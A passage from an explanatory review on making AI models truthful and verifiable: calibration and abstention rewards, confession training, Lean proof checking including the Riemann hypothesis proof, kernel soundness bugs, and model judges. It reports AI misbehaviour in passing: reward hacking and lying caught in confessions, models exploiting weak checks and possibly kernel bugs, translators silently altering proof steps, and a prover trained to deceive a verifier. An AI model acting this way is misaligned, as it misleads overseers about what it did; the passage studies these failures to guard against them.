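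The improvement was smaller in mathematics. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy, but a separate classifier was equally well calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones (0.78 against 0.67). First training the model to imitate a stronger model's analyses of uncertainty closed that gap but lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The method still left an average gap of about 21 points between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

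Good confidence estimates also make it more useful to have a model answer the same question several times. Across seven question sets, weighting each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

In the derivation, $p$ is the chance of matching the answer key, so this reward can also teach a model to confidently repeat the key's mistakes. The experiments also gave the model no reason to exaggerate, such as a user who wanted reassurance, so they test calibration more than truth-directedness.

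### Rewarding abstention

A model trained with the confidence-based reward always answers, even when its confidence is only 20%, and the user decides how to use the answer. Some applications need a model that can decline to answer, but Kirichenko and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* (2025) that training for reasoning often made models worse at declining questions they couldn't answer.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used the threshold score described earlier as a training reward and varied the penalty for wrong answers. On logic puzzles, models trained with high penalties answered more cautiously than those trained with low ones. Each model did best at roughly the level of risk it was trained for.

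A drawback of this method is that the developer must choose the penalty in advance. A history student and a pharmacist might want different thresholds, and calibrated confidence estimates would let each apply their own. But the researchers found a good use for a set of models trained with different penalties. A question goes to the most cautious model first and passes to a less cautious one only if the first abstains.

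### Training a model to be honest

All these rewards require a person or system that can recognise a correct answer or step. Other methods try to change what determines a model's statements.

OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions separates the reward for an answer from the reward for reporting on it honestly. After the model answers, it is asked to report whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards that report only for honesty, and admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

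OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations unlike its training, including ones likely to elicit made-up facts and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out a failure in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved its honesty. The method depends on the truth being easier to report than a second, consistent lie, and on the model recognising what it did wrong. If Mythos 5 sincerely concluded that its targets were simulated, its confession could have been honest and still left out the main problem. A confession also doesn't correct the original answer, so it helps only if someone reads it and acts on it.

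Anthropic has tried teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' rate of misbehaviour dropped to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on situations that resembled the test raised test scores but didn't improve results on separate audits.

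That comparison is encouraging because giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. But the experiments concern ethical conduct in general, and they don't show whether, during a long task, such a model would report a skipped software test or notice that its surroundings were real.

Such results may not extend far. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it comes from a team with access to the models and is consistent with the failure of the narrower training in *Teaching Claude Why*.

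In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change, a "Scientist AI" with no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To account for uncertainty, the system would consider several theories at once and give a less extreme probability to a conclusion on which they disagreed.

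This design targets truth more directly than the others, because nothing in the intended objective rewards pleasing a user or completing a task. The system could still be confidently wrong if it considered only wrong theories. Computing probabilities over every plausible theory is also impossible in practice, so developers would have to train an approximation. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report a full system to compare with current models.

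### What each method has improved

The experiments used different models and measured different things, so they don't support a single ranking.

| What earns the reward | Improvement found | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | Much higher accuracy on single attempts | Flawed traces can earn full reward, and confidence may carry no information |
| Correct steps | Fewer right answers with faulty reasoning | Step labels are expensive, and estimated ones can be wrong |
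| A trained grader's approval | Very strong results on competition proofs | The writer may learn to fool the grader |
| Correct answer with accurate confidence | Much better calibration at similar accuracy | Calibration is worse on unfamiliar questions |
| Correct answer or abstention | Control over how readily a model answers | The developer must choose the penalty in advance |
| Honest confession | More admissions of failure | The original answer doesn't improve |

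Developers could combine several of these rewards. Confidence-based rewards already include correctness, and DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards both a good proof and an accurate assessment of it. But some combinations would conflict. If admitting a mistake in a confession also reduced the reward for the answer, training would encourage the model to hide the mistake, so OpenAI kept the two rewards separate.

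Researchers could also test whether these gains hold when honesty may displease the user. They might train one copy of a model with the confidence-based reward and another with an ordinary outcome reward, then put both in conversations where users clearly prefer certainty. If the first copy still gave 60% confidence to answers that were right 60% of the time, the training would have improved its truthfulness under pressure as well as its calibration in tests without that pressure.

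## Proof checkers and other external verification

A model still makes mistakes after training with any of these rewards, but a sound checker, which never accepts a wrong answer, can stop them from reaching the user. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem in each independent attempt, and a sound checker that also recognises every valid proof checks each one. The system's chance of finding a valid proof in 500 attempts is the model's pass@500, which is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. If all 500 attempts fail, the user gets no proof rather than a false one, because the checker rejects every invalid proof.

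### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write both mathematical statements and their proofs. A formal proof, as Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it, is one that someone has checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Here is a very short one:

```lean
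theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" can be turned into a proof of "q and p". The second line proves this by extracting the proofs of q and p from h and joining them in that order.

Lean passes this to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each part proves what it must. The kernel finds that `h.right` proves q and `h.left` proves p, so the pair proves "q and p", which matches the statement. If a model had written the parts in the opposite order, the pair would prove "p and q" and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks a proof with millions of parts the same way.

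*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that all proofs in Lean have to pass its kernel, so mistakes by a proof's author or in the rest of Lean can't let a false proof through.

Until recently, the work required to write formal proofs limited their use. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

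### Checkers that make mistakes

Most checkers outside formal mathematics, like the trained proof graders described earlier, sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, the checker accepts those and 9 of the 900 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem with only 10 correct answers, it accepts those and about 10 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 50% of the accepted answers are correct.

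Harder problems therefore need stricter checking. Getting back to 92% on the harder problem would require a checker that accepts only about one in 1,100 wrong answers. Extra attempts by the model don't help, because they raise the chance that the checker accepts something but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

A second checker can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The table assumes that both checkers accept every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones.

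| Share of answers that are correct | Correct among those accepted by one checker | Correct among those accepted by two independent checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |

If the two checkers always miss the same errors, the second catches no errors that the first misses, and the figures in the last column are the same as those in the middle column.

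### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most prominent test of this arrangement so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). There was no ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

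Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such releases. He recommends checking whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof depends on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities resolved all four questions satisfactorily within a day.

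The first answer was independent of Alpöge and Claude. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that the new code proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy, so malicious instructions in the original files couldn't have interfered with them.

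*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author add new axioms, and any theorem is easy to prove if it has itself been added as an axiom.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It proves the same five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all six accepted it.

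### What people contributed, and what the proof measures

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how the work was divided. Alpöge set out to combine two different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" Alpöge. Among other things, it proposed how many times to repeat a construction called a theta lift, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The argument also builds on one that Stepanov had used on a related problem, and more than 700 people had contributed to Mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics.

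The proof is excellent evidence of Claude's capability when working with an expert, since it settles a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer since 1859. Torres cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of guided work and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is also excellent evidence for the combined system of model, mathematician and checkers, because any mistake in it would have had to get past every checker.

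The released proof has no errors because Lean rejects faulty steps and an author can keep revising until it accepts them. Without that checking, a model that wrote 17 million lines, each with an independent 99.9999% chance of being right, would have about a one in 24 million chance of getting the whole proof right. The finished code doesn't record how many attempts failed, so it doesn't show how often Claude makes mistakes on its own. A very error-prone model could have produced the same file with enough attempts.

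To find the unaided error rate, researchers would have to collect a model's proofs before any checking and grade them all. OpenAI's October release gives only a rough indication. Xena reports that it contained 722 papers, of which about 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1% of them, but the figure includes only errors that someone has found.

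A proof can also be checked before anyone understands it. People can already rely on the Lean proof to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a readable proof that explains why. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

### Proofs about software

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the same arrangement to ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) notes that the proofs total 180 million lines and concern the compiled code, which is what a processor runs.

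The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of inputs and looking for crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that none remain. Even an eight-byte input has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Claude instead had to prove that no input could make the program fail. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it wrote the proofs for Rocq, another proof checker, at about 600,000 lines per program. In the process it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes.

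EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library, and not everything a library can do.
- It covers inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- It applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so the same library compiled for a different processor would need its own proof.
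- It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmer wrote into the code as checks).

A program can meet all these conditions and still give wrong results. If a spreadsheet library left out the last row whenever it added up a column, it would never crash, and the proof would succeed unless an assertion tested the total. Proving that a program behaves correctly requires a precise description of correct behavior, which sometimes exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard.

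Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the limits of Anthropic's guarantee support it.

### Whether the statement means what people intended

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no model could prove it, so the failure to find a proof would eventually expose the mistake.

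Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version that replaced the equation with a subtraction that had to equal 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, just as 20 − 20 is. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true, but it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

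An expert can spot such a trick in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's example is the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions needed for its statement, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, but Karazoupis's trick shows why that isn't conclusive.

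Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code never states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

Formal code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the accompanying paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found this in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. A model that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without reporting the change. Lean's check then confirms the theorem but not the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues add that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the other worst-case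 theorems, this one doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

### Whether the checker is sound

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, and Lean accepted it only because the kernel had omitted a check (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). It also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving the report, and warned in the release notes that the bug would have let someone prove any theorem at all (Lean, 2026).

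In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. The comparison fits the Collatz case, but better evidence for independent checkers arrived within days. A researcher at OpenAI used AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one found. It is much harder to get a false proof past two checkers with different bugs than past one, but it is still possible.

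A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision, together with a proof that it accepts only proofs that hold in set theory. That soundness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do. Lean's official kernel checked the soundness proof, so the argument looks slightly circular, but to let a false proof through, a bug would have to corrupt that check and also affect the proof at hand.

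Even a perfect kernel runs on other software, which can have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime, the layer of code that Lean programs need to run. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover the runtime. To guard against such bugs, Lean's developers translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because a compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to affect both versions in the same way. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both versions on the Riemann proof.

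Models may look for bugs in the kernel because exploiting one is easier than proving a theorem. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent do this without being asked. But models have exploited weaknesses in less rigorous checks during training, so it makes sense to fix the kernel before an agent tries.

### Models that prove their own answers

Some problems have a simple check that needs no general proof language. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12. A model can support this answer with the equation $3\times84-4\times60=12$, and a short program can then confirm that 12 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides 84 and 60 must also divide $3\times84-4\times60$, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. A model that answered 6 couldn't support it with such an equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 84 and 60 always gives a multiple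 of 12.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. They call a model self-proving if, with high probability on a typical question, it gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier of it. The requirement on the verifier is stricter because it applies to every question. No model, however capable or deceptive, can convince the verifier of a wrong answer except with a small probability. This protects users even when the model makes mistakes.

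A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters found the right divisor 99.8% of the time after ordinary training, but it couldn't prove any of its answers. After learning from examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning, with the verifier's acceptance as the reward, raised this to 78.3%. Adding intermediate calculations to the examples did better, at 96%. A user who accepted only proved answers would lose some correct ones but would never get a wrong one. The method requires a verifier, and nobody has devised one for questions such as whether a patient needs surgery.

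### Running code

When a problem involves calculation, a model can write a program and let a computer run it. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues compared this with written reasoning, using OpenAI's Codex. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics questions, was 65.6% with written reasoning and 72.0% with programs. When the researchers replaced the numbers with much larger ones, accuracy fell to 23.1% and 61.2% respectively.

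Running a program prevents mistakes in arithmetic but not mistakes in deciding what to calculate, as with the small kiwis. Programmers can catch more errors by testing a program on cases with known answers, although it may still fail on cases they didn't think of. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses mistakes that break a program's unwritten rules without causing a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. This extends checking to errors that fuzzing can't detect, but it relies on the model's judgement instead of a firm rule about what counts as a failure.

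### Voting and model judges

If no program can check an answer, sampling several answers and taking the most common one can still improve accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported that this raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no new training, but it can't remove an error that the model makes most of the time.

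Using different models would help more if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

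Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. If the models instead tend to get the same questions wrong, both might be wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 6%. Both would then be right on 70%, and an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 8% of the time. Agreement would still be evidence that an answer is right, but a user who assumed independence would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of about four.

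A model can also judge another model's answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences between answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That is good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for human preferences, but not that it can recognise correct answers. On a small set of mathematics questions, it misjudged 14 of 20 cases, often accepting a mistake in an answer to a problem it could solve by itself. When it first solved the problem separately and used its own solution as a reference, it misjudged only 3. Solving the problem first made its judgement more independent of the answer it was given, but this can't help when its own solution contains the same mistake.

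In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make answers easier to judge. They trained a small model to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They also trained a larger model to play two roles, a helpful one rewarded for correct solutions that the small model accepted and a deceptive one rewarded for wrong solutions that it accepted. Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful role's solutions, but they got worse at spotting errors in the deceptive role's solutions.
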